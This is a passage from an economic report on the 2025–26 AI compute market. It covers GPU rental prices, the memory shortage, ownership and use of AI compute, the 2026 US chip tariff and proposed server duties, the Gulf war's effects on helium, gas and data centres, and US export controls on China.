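Posted prices hid much of the shortage. A cloud company usually sets a fixed hourly rate for customers without a contract and changes it only occasionally, so when demand rises, it runs out of machines before it raises the price. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which gives most weight to the big clouds, went from $2.81 an hour in December 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, even though H100s rented by the hour had sold out by February.

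Hourly rates rose later. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its rates by about 30 per cent in June, and Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of GPU time by about 20 per cent in July. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that Nebius added another 17 to 21 per cent on four Nvidia models from October. If both Nebius increases applied to the same chip, its rate would be more than 50 per cent above the May level.

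By mid-October, H100s rented from specialist cloud companies cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate was $3.53, in a sample of only 36 listings. Quotes for newer chips vary even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for a B200 in late November, while SemiAnalysis's composite was $3.68 in April. Much of that gap probably comes from different methods, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the price rose.

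### Who got supply

Memory producers served data centres first. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a report on TrendForce's research, says that phone makers' allocations stayed tight and that PC makers kept buying in the fourth quarter because they expected even less supply in 2027. Some server customers got chips at below-market prices because long-term agreements kept their prices within a set range. They were like developers A and B in the contest example, whose fixed-price contracts meant that a general price rise fell mainly on their rival.

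SemiAnalysis reports that memory producers charge Nvidia much less than they charge hyperscalers. AMD puts more memory on each accelerator than Nvidia does, buys in smaller volumes and gets no such discount. A developer that chose AMD's chips to avoid depending on Nvidia would therefore have been more exposed to the memory shock.

Accelerator rentals have a similar hierarchy. Contracts of four or five years go mostly to AI laboratories, which take 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest chips in a single deal and often help to design the cluster. The cloud company can use such a contract to borrow cheaply. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to a laboratory, so that lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit. Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups usually rent for one to three years. By early 2026 some were offering to sign for more than four years and pay over 20 per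 cent in advance to secure capacity. Customers who rent by the hour got whatever capacity remained.

SemiAnalysis found that the large laboratories were also renewing contracts for H100s they had rented two or three years earlier, often at the original price, which kept those chips unavailable to smaller customers. By early 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of 64 older GPUs had none available.

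These terms are especially hard on universities. A research group renting 64 H100s for a year at the March price would owe about $1.3 million, with roughly $330,000 of it in advance, and few research grants allow for that. Most universities also lacked access to public machines large enough to use instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found before the shortage that large American companies dominated AI supercomputing, while Britain, Germany and Japan, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles.

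The shortage both hurt and helped smaller cloud companies, known in the industry as neoclouds. They pay 5 to 10 per cent more for servers than hyperscalers, and some had to postpone expansion. Those that already owned H100s and had rented them out on short contracts could raise their prices within months. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, planned to double its data-centre capacity in 2026. It also cited an estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so the neocloud business is also concentrated.

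The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that by December 2026 AI start-ups were quietly trying to resell surplus compute. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, summarises the same report and adds that rents on multi-year contracts were falling. Brokers profit from resale, so they have reason to exaggerate it. If the brokers are right, start-ups that signed long contracts at the peak will pay above the market rate for years, while newcomers can rent the surplus.

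### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about a quarter, most of it in its own TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

No company publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI builds the estimate in several steps.

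1. It estimates how many accelerators each chip designer sold, mainly from the designers' revenue and average chip prices.
2. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them.
3. It divides Nvidia's sales using the company's own statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending help to split that half between them.
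4. It converts revenue into chips, allowing for the discount that hyperscalers get. If they make up half the market and pay 10 per cent less than everyone else, a dollar buys them (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.06 times as many chips as it buys on average.
5. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents and puts what remains under "Other", which is mostly neoclouds.

The weakest step is splitting Nvidia's sales by company. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024, and Epoch AI adjusted them by one or two percentage points per company to fit what Nvidia said in 2025. Errors in the split mostly move chips among the five companies, so their combined share is more reliable than any single company's. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, weeks or months before the chips run in a data centre.

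Epoch AI has put the five companies' combined share of world AI compute at 71 per cent, at over 70 per cent in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and at about two-thirds in its newsletter. A bookkeeping error probably explains most of the gap. Until 15 April 2026, Epoch's data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Seventy-one per cent of the corrected total of 20 million is 14.2 million, which is 68 per cent of the uncorrected 21 million. The error may not be the whole explanation, because Epoch published the figure of over 70 per cent on 6 April, before the correction. A separate figure of about 60 per cent is the five companies' share of Nvidia compute alone.

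At the end of April, Epoch AI added chips smuggled into China despite export controls, which it estimates at 0.3 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the 71 per cent figure excludes these chips, including them would lower it to between 66 and 70 per cent. The upward trend is more certain than the level, since the newsletter's older figures also show a rise, from about 60 per cent to two-thirds.

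### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of this compute, yet they were two of its three largest users at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates developers' use from disclosures of electrical power, spending on compute, and the size of known data centres. The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable because the company has published its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew to about 17 times its initial level over those two years. The estimate for Google DeepMind is a wide range, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

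Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's later median estimates put their combined use at 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them; if it takes two, 12 million were running and they used just over half. The remaining compute went to other language models, advertising and recommendation systems, image and video generation, and scientific work.

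OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two companies together held 20 per cent and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's each year, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, since nobody expects these growth rates to last that long. The two companies showed little sign of slowing by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips grew about 2.5-fold.

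### Did the shortage cause the concentration?

Ownership became more concentrated while compute was getting cheaper. Most of the eight-point rise in the hyperscalers' share came between the first quarter of 2024 and October 2025, while the one-year rent of an H100 fell by about 40 per cent. The later price rise can't explain the earlier concentration. The better explanation is that the five companies had the money and customers to expand quickly, and that Google and Amazon could add chips they designed themselves to those they bought from Nvidia.

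The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales fell when the shortage started. Nvidia said that all five accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that other customers led the growth in that quarter. Earlier in 2025, four of them had accounted for about half without Meta. This is only one quarter of data, and Nvidia's sales exclude TPUs and Trainium chips, but these figures don't suggest that higher memory prices immediately pushed smaller buyers out.

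The growth of the largest AI companies also helped to drive prices up. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both attribute the tight rental market largely to demand from AI companies, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely sources of that demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it both needed more compute and could pay for it. The largest buyers would have gained share as their revenue grew, whatever happened to prices, so comparing prices and shares can't separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of the AI boom. The American chip tariff of January 2026 is a less likely cause of the higher rental prices, since it exempted chips for data centres in the United States.

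The shortage may still have added to concentration through rationing. Large customers got multi-year contracts and better prices, while smaller clouds cancelled projects that would have competed with theirs. These accounts make it plausible that the shortage increased concentration, but they don't measure by how much. A proper test would compare clouds that had memory contracts before prices jumped with similar clouds that had none. It would also need ownership data for 2026, which may be harder to interpret. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to sell some directly to Anthropic. Those chips would count as Anthropic's, so the hyperscalers' share could fall even though the chips went to one of the largest developers.

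In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

### Entrants and exits

None of the five leading American developers stopped frontier training in 2025 or 2026. The table shows the number of main changes, including new laboratories that raised at least $1 billion.

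| What happened in 2025–26 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Continued at the frontier | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta |
| Continued under a new owner | xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 |
| Raised $1 billion or more, but remained outside the five largest compute users | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, AMI Labs |
| Stopped training the largest models | 01.AI, in China, in January 2025 |

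The one exit, by 01.AI, came before memory prices jumped. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only large technology companies could afford to keep training the biggest models, which refers to the ordinary cost of frontier training. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025, and AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors were still willing to back newcomers during the shortage.

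The shortage led one developer to give up compute that it could have used. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a newer site, for up to $15 billion a year. Attributing the whole sum to Colossus 1 gives an upper bound of $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, more than twice the one-year market rate. High rents increase the income an owner gives up by using its own chips, as the contest model predicts, and here the chips went to a larger rival. SpaceXAI remains at the frontier and plans to expand the newer site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

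The growth of the leaders has been a bigger obstacle for the new laboratories than the price of hardware. Suppose a newcomer needs a tenth as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or about 174,000 H100s. A year's rent would have cost $2.6 billion at the October 2025 price and $3.6 billion at the March 2026 price, so a laboratory with $3 billion could have afforded it in October but not in March. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026. Renting a tenth of that larger fleet would cost more than $14 billion a year at the March price, or somewhat less with newer chips, which provide the same computing power for less money. Even at the October price, it would cost over $10 billion, several times what any of the four had raised in a single round.

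## The 2026 US chip tariff and the Gulf war

Two more shocks hit AI hardware in 2026 while memory prices were climbing, and both looked serious enough to change who could train frontier models, or where. In January the United States imposed a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips. The duty applied to almost none of the hardware that frontier developers buy, although the government has since considered versions that would cover it. At the end of February the United States went to war with Iran, and the fighting cut off Qatar's gas and helium and damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

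### Which chips the duty covers

President Trump imposed the duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 15 January. It is based on a Commerce Department finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 per cent of those it needs. The department recommended a narrow duty immediately, then broader tariffs after trade talks, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

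The duty applies to an import only if it meets three conditions. The import must fall under one of three customs codes for computers and their parts. It must be, or contain, a logic chip whose speed and memory bandwidth both lie within one of two narrow bands. And the chip's intended use must not qualify for an exemption.

The government measures a chip's speed as "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. One tariff band covers scores from 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other covers scores from 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The table compares the makers' published specifications with these bands.

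| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, too fast |

The duty doesn't apply to the B200 and its successors because their performance exceeds the bands' upper limits. A frontier developer importing the newest accelerators therefore doesn't need an exemption.

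Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption for letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country in the first half of 2026 with little or none of the duty paid. The bands probably explain more of it, because many of those machines would have held accelerators above the upper limit, and others no accelerator of this class. The sum is more useful as a measure of what a broader tariff could reach. At 25 per cent, the duty on all of it would have been $35.8 billion in six months.

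### Who still pays

*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the duty is aimed at H200 and MI325X chips on their way to China. These chips are made outside the United States, but licensing rules published at the same time as the tariff require chips bound for China to enter the country first for independent testing. Entry triggers the duty, and the government does not refund it when the chips leave, although it refunds many other duties on re-export.

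The tariff works like a levy on exports to China. President Trump had already said he wanted 25 per cent of these sales. On a chip valued at $30,000, the government collects $7,500, and the seller and the Chinese buyer have to settle who bears it.

Someone who buys the same chips for use in the United States can claim one of seven exemptions, which cover data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. The first four exemptions matter most to AI developers, and three of those four have unusual definitions.

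A "U.S. data center" means a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Based on the cost of Epoch AI's model site, 100 megawatts would cost about $3.8 billion to build. Because the load must be new, an owner who refits an old building, even a large one, with faster chips may not qualify.

A "startup" means an emerging growth company under American securities law. Such a company has annual revenue below about $1.2 billion and, if it has listed its shares, did so no more than about five years ago. A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing, would qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

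Research and development includes any systematic study aimed at new knowledge or at applying it, including the design of prototypes, which seems broad enough to cover most AI training. But the exemption is for research "involving these chips", and it is unclear from the annex whether that includes research that only runs on them. The instructions also don't specify what evidence importers need. Customs officials usually demand records of actual use when a duty depends on it, which is a small burden for a company with a trade department and a larger one for a company without.

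### Scale or location?

The table shows how the rule would treat buyers of H200s in different positions.

| Buyer | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler adding 300 megawatts in Texas | None | Data-centre exemption |
| A young laboratory with a 20-megawatt site and little revenue | None | Startup exemption |
| A large cloud company adding 20 megawatts for paying customers | 25 per cent | No exemption clearly fits |
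| Any of these companies building in Norway | None | The chips never enter the United States |
| A seller sending chips through the United States to China | 25 per cent | The use is abroad |

The tariff mainly hurts established companies with modest commercial sites, because large sites and young companies are exempt. Unless such a company qualifies for another exemption, it would owe $7.5 million on 1,000 chips at $30,000 each. It could avoid the duty by renting space in someone else's large data centre, because the exemption depends on the facility, not the tenant. If many companies did this, the rule would further concentrate data-centre ownership without changing the number of developers.

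The rule favours building in the United States less than its exemptions suggest. Every exemption requires the chips to be used in the United States, but a company that ships chips directly from Taiwan to Norway owes no American duty anyway. The exemptions therefore remove a reason to build abroad but don't add a reason to build in the United States. The rule clearly penalises only chips that enter the United States and are then re-exported.

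### Proposals to tax servers

The broader tariff the Commerce Department recommended as a later phase would have different effects. The proclamation required a review of the market for data-centre chips by 1 July to help the president decide whether to change the duty. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, noted that the government had still not published the review in late August, so anyone planning American capacity had to guess what the duty would be.

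On 27 August Politico reported, citing eight unnamed sources, that officials were considering duties on products that contain chips, including laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). The report said Commerce officials had warned in private that the January exemptions might not carry over. It also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a quota that would let each company import chips duty-free up to a volume tied to the American production it had pledged. A week later, Lutnick said in public that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and that others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

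A quota of this kind would go to chipmakers, and frontier developers don't make chips in their own factories. TSMC already has a version. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* describes a deal with Taiwan that includes $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, and preferential treatment under Section 232 for companies that expand American capacity. The terms the Commerce Department announced in January let a Taiwanese company import 2.5 times the planned capacity of an American plant duty-free while building it, and 1.5 times once the plant is running. For a plant designed for 20,000 wafers a month, that is 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

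In February the Financial Times reported a plan to let TSMC pass these allowances on to its large American customers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The plan would turn a general tariff into a selective shock. In the three-developer contest, the weakest developer starts with 14 per cent of the effort. If a server tariff raised its costs by 15 per cent and left its rivals' costs unchanged, its share would fall to 7 per cent.

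Renting chips might do little to soften this. Amazon would get its chips duty-free but could still charge its customers more, like the protected sellers in the European antidumping cases.

The strongest claim about who would be left out comes from the American think tank CSIS. Its 2025 paper *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warned that a 100 per cent chip tariff could raise the cost of AI servers by as much as 75 per cent and price smaller firms out of frontier development. Such a rise would add about 45 per cent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site. The claim about smaller firms is an untested prediction, though it fits the case of a newcomer whose investors will put up only a limited amount. A later CSIS brief, *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, puts the extra cost of a 100 per cent tariff on chips and everything containing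 them at $1.4 trillion, though CSIS doesn't expect the government to go that far.

### What a 25 per cent tariff on servers might do

The most detailed estimate for a 25 per cent rate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies would pay the tariff, so the estimate is also lobbying. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026) calculates its figure in three steps.

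1. A 25 per cent duty on semiconductors amounts to a 15.6 per cent tax on building a data centre.
2. A tax of that size would lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20 per cent of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030.
3. The lost construction would come to about $450 billion, or $90 billion a year, and put 243,000 jobs at risk.

Stan reports that the calculation assumes companies import 80 per cent of their compute. A 25 per cent duty on that share adds 20 per cent to the cost of compute, so a 15.6 per cent tax on the whole project implies that compute is 78 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. That is on the high side, because compute's share is about two-thirds by the Bank of Italy economists' figures, which would reduce the tax to 13 per cent.

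If a 15.6 per cent tax cuts construction by 20 per cent, then each 1 per cent rise in cost reduces it by about 1.3 per cent. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), a model from another think tank, uses the same ratio for technology goods generally and takes it from an academic study. But when server prices rose by 10 to 20 per cent during the 2026 memory shortage, forecasters still expected the hyperscalers to nearly double their capital spending that year. Demand was growing so fast that it hid any effect of price, so the ratio may still be right in the long run, but the evidence from 2026 gives little support for a 20 per cent cut.

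CCIA's conversion of lost spending into lost GDP is weaker still, because it counts all the lost spending as lost output. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so when a company cancels an order for an imported server, investment and imports fall together and output hardly changes. On CCIA's own assumptions, about 62 per cent of the spending goes on imported compute, so the direct loss of output would be nearer 38 per cent of the headline figure.

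In October CCIA doubled its estimate. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) puts $900 billion of construction at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year, with the same 15.6 per cent tax. The increase comes mainly from larger building plans and a later five-year window. At the most extreme, if all of the $180 billion moved abroad, it would pay for fewer than five gigawatt-sized sites a year. CCIA doesn't separate the projects that would move from those that companies would cancel or delay, which is the split needed to judge dispersion.

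The October paper also has trade data relevant to how such a tariff would combine with the memory shortage. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9 per cent while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell by a further 24 per cent and value more than doubled. A percentage duty rises with the price. If higher memory prices raise the price of a server from $100,000 to $120,000, a 25 per cent duty rises from $25,000 to $30,000, so the tariff would make every other increase in hardware prices a quarter larger.

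CCIA asked the government to keep the data-centre exemption, drop its 100-megawatt minimum and apply the same exemption to any new trade measures. The minimum does little harm while the duty covers only two older chips, but it would matter a lot if the government taxed all servers and kept the minimum in place.

### The position in December 2026

Meanwhile, the government was preparing tariffs by another route. After the Supreme Court ruled in February against the tariffs President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, officials turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties against countries whose trade practices they judge unfair. In March they opened an investigation into industrial overcapacity in 16 economies, chosen for their large trade surpluses or idle factories (EY, 2026).

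The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled against 14 of the 16 trade partners on 25 November. *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (China Money Network, 2026) lists the draft rates, including 20 per cent for China, 18 per cent for several South-East Asian countries, and 15 per cent for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Vietnam, a large source of American server imports, faces up to 35 per cent, or 20 per cent if it signs a trade agreement. The office has not yet decided on Mexico.

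For AI, the exclusions matter more than the rates. 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, found that the list for Taiwan leaves out servers, processing units, network switches and integrated circuits, whatever their use. 안 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper ETNews that the notice for South Korea also leaves out chips and computing equipment. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers that arrive separately are excluded only if they are for civil aircraft.

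A company that imports a finished rack would therefore pay nothing extra, while one that imports the parts and assembles the rack in Texas would pay duty on some of them. The 1991 screen duty had the same flaw and sent laptop assembly abroad. The incentive to assemble abroad is much smaller for racks. A screen could be half the cost of a laptop, but if separately shipped power and cooling parts came to 5 per cent of a $3 million rack, a 15 per cent duty would add $22,500, or less than 1 per cent. Taiwan's rate could still rise, since 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* notes a fallback option of up to 25 per cent.

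None of this was in force at the beginning of December. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the office had given no date for a final decision and that written comments were due by 5 January 2027. Hearings start on 25 January. The January 2026 duty and its exemptions remained in place, and the wider Section 232 tariff on servers was still only planned.

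The tariff has so far had almost no effect on the number of frontier developers or the location of their sites. Uncertainty about future duties may have had a slightly larger effect. A company that fears a 25 per cent duty next year has a reason to import servers this year, and the companies best able to buy early are those with cash and long-term supply contracts. This would slightly favour concentration, but nobody has measured the effect, and the ordinary rush for scarce hardware would look the same in the data.

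### Helium and gas

The Gulf war threatened supply itself. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states. Most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. In early March Qatar's state energy company halted production of liquefied natural gas (LNG) after drones hit its plants. Missiles later damaged its main export site at Ras Laffan, and the company said about 17 per cent of its export capacity would be out of service for three to five years.

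Qatar also supplied about a third of the world's helium, which its plants separate from natural gas while making LNG. Chip factories use helium to keep wafers at an even temperature during etching, and for some steps they have no good substitute. Helium is hard to stockpile because the liquid slowly warms and boils off, and a shipping container keeps it for only about six or seven weeks. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their memory, bought well over half its helium from Qatar.

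Taiwan worried about its electricity supply. It generates nearly half its power from gas, imports almost all of that gas, and bought about a third of it from Qatar. Its gas companies were required to hold only about 11 days' supply. TSMC uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, and the 1999 earthquake had shown how much TSMC's output depends on the grid.

That spring, pessimistic forecasters reasoned from these facts that if the strait stayed closed, Korean memory plants would run low on helium within a couple of months, Taiwan would have to ration power, and the supply of accelerators would shrink for everyone.

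Sceptics argued that chipmakers could outbid almost any other user for helium, which is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. Chipmaking takes perhaps a quarter of the world's helium, so the two-thirds that came from elsewhere was more than twice what the factories needed. Taiwan could also buy natural gas from other countries at a higher price and burn more coal. TSMC told investors in April that it had several helium suppliers and safety stocks, and expected no effect on its operations in the near term. A ceasefire that month also undercut the worst forecasts, which had assumed a closure lasting many months.

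Hardware prices during the year fit the sceptical reading better. The largest rise in DRAM contract prices came in the first quarter, on terms that buyers and producers had mostly negotiated before the war. If factories had been running out of helium, later increases should have grown as stocks ran down, but they shrank. The main causes of the shortage, the shift towards HBM and the demand for AI, also predate the war.

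This is weak evidence, since a demand boom of that size would hide a small loss of output. It rules out a collapse in chip supply, but memory might still have been a few per cent cheaper without the war. With part of Ras Laffan out of service for years, there would also be less spare supply to absorb the next disruption.

Gas prices jumped in Asia and Europe, but American buyers were partly insulated because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its LNG export terminals were already running close to capacity. In April OpenAI paused its planned Stargate site in Britain, citing energy costs and regulation. British electricity was expensive before the war, so the war doesn't fully explain the decision. Still, more expensive imported gas favors concentration, because it makes the United States, where most frontier training already happens, more attractive by comparison.

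### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Cloud companies protect customers from accidents by dividing each region into groups of buildings, usually three, far enough apart that a fire or flood won't reach them all. In the Emirates the attack disabled two of the three groups at once. The design relies on failures being independent, but an enemy can choose to hit several groups together.

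These were general cloud sites that served banks, shops and government offices, and their loss did not set back frontier training the way losing one of the largest American clusters would. A training run is also easier to recover than a bank's payment system, because developers save copies of a model every few hours and can restart from the last one if they have another cluster free. But they can't quickly replace the hardware, particularly in a year when customers had booked most new capacity months ahead.

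The strikes mattered more for companies' plans. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had spent two years offering developers land, power and money. The Emirati company G42 is building the largest project, Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Stargate UAE as a target.

A gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and uses about $590 million of electricity a year. By a rough calculation, if a Gulf government supplied that electricity free, the saving would cover an expected annual loss of 1.6 per cent of the site's value. An owner who put the yearly chance of total destruction above 1.6 per cent would do better to build elsewhere and pay for power. With half-price electricity, the limit is 0.8 per cent. The tolerable chance of a strike is higher, because drones damage buildings without destroying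 every server in them, so few sites would be totally destroyed. Even so, the risk of a strike in a country that has just been under attack could easily exceed that level.

On the pessimistic reading, the Gulf has lost its main advantage and developers will concentrate further in the United States. In an early sign of this, Pure Data Centre Group, a British developer with a site in Abu Dhabi, paused new investment in the region that spring. Its chief executive said nobody would commit large sums until things settled.

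Sceptics answer that developers were drawn to the Gulf more by capital and quick permits than by cheap power, at a time when American developers were waiting years for grid connections. Much of the money comes from governments that want data centres on their own soil for policy reasons and can absorb risks that a commercial insurer would refuse. Governments can also provide air defence, which private developers cannot. OpenAI and its partners did not cancel Stargate UAE in the weeks after the strikes, when construction was already well advanced.

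Owners can harden a site by putting generators and cooling plant behind walls, burying cables, or splitting a gigawatt over several smaller sites with fast links between them. Adding 10 per cent to construction spending would cost $3.8 billion, or $380 million a year over ten years. That is worth paying only if it lowers the yearly expected loss by more than one per cent of the site's value.

The public decisions made in the spring look more like delays than cancellations or moves. What happened afterward is harder to establish, because companies publicize new sites but seldom say when they have built one somewhere else instead. Delay also reduces a site's share of frontier capacity. The largest clusters grow more than threefold in a year, so a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi in 2028 would be a much smaller part of the frontier than the same gigawatt in 2026. Who would legally control it matters more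 for oversight than for cost.

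## Export controls on China as a cost shock to one country

The January 2026 duty fell mainly on chips bound for China, which were already under export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators Chinese companies can buy, while American developers have bought as many as they could afford. No other cost shock to frontier AI has been as selective or lasted as long. Chinese developers have paid more for compute than their American rivals and had much less of it, yet more of them release models close to the frontier now than when the controls began.

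### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls and has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exports to China of the most advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment need licences, which BIS usually refuses. Nvidia designs the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, to stay within the limits. |
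| October 2023 | Tighter limits also cover the H800. Nvidia designs the much slower H20. |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to HBM. |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announces that it won't enforce it. |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence. Washington lifts this restriction in July, but Beijing then restricts imports. |
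| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 sales to China case by case. |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely need a licence. |

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) permits sales only if the exporter certifies that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Chinese companies that wanted the same chips for sites outside China still faced a presumption of denial.

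Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, noted that this was legal, and that BIS might lack the power to police cloud contracts because its authority concerns the movement of goods. The November rule therefore regulates the export of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and providers already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

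The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company. A rule aimed at China may thus increase the hyperscalers' share of compute in other countries.

### What compute costs a Chinese developer

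How much more a Chinese developer pays depends on how it gets its chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with a combined peak speed equal to about 220,000 H100s. It also lists the resale value of three black-market deals. The table converts these figures to the price of one H100's worth of compute, alongside the $30,000 that an unrestricted buyer might pay.

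| Route | Price of one H100-equivalent | Compared with $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted purchase | $30,000 | 1.0 |
| H200 under licence, if the buyer bears the whole duty | $37,500 | 1.25 |
| Smuggled chips | $48,000–52,000 | 1.6–1.7 |
| H20 | $82,000 | 2.7 |

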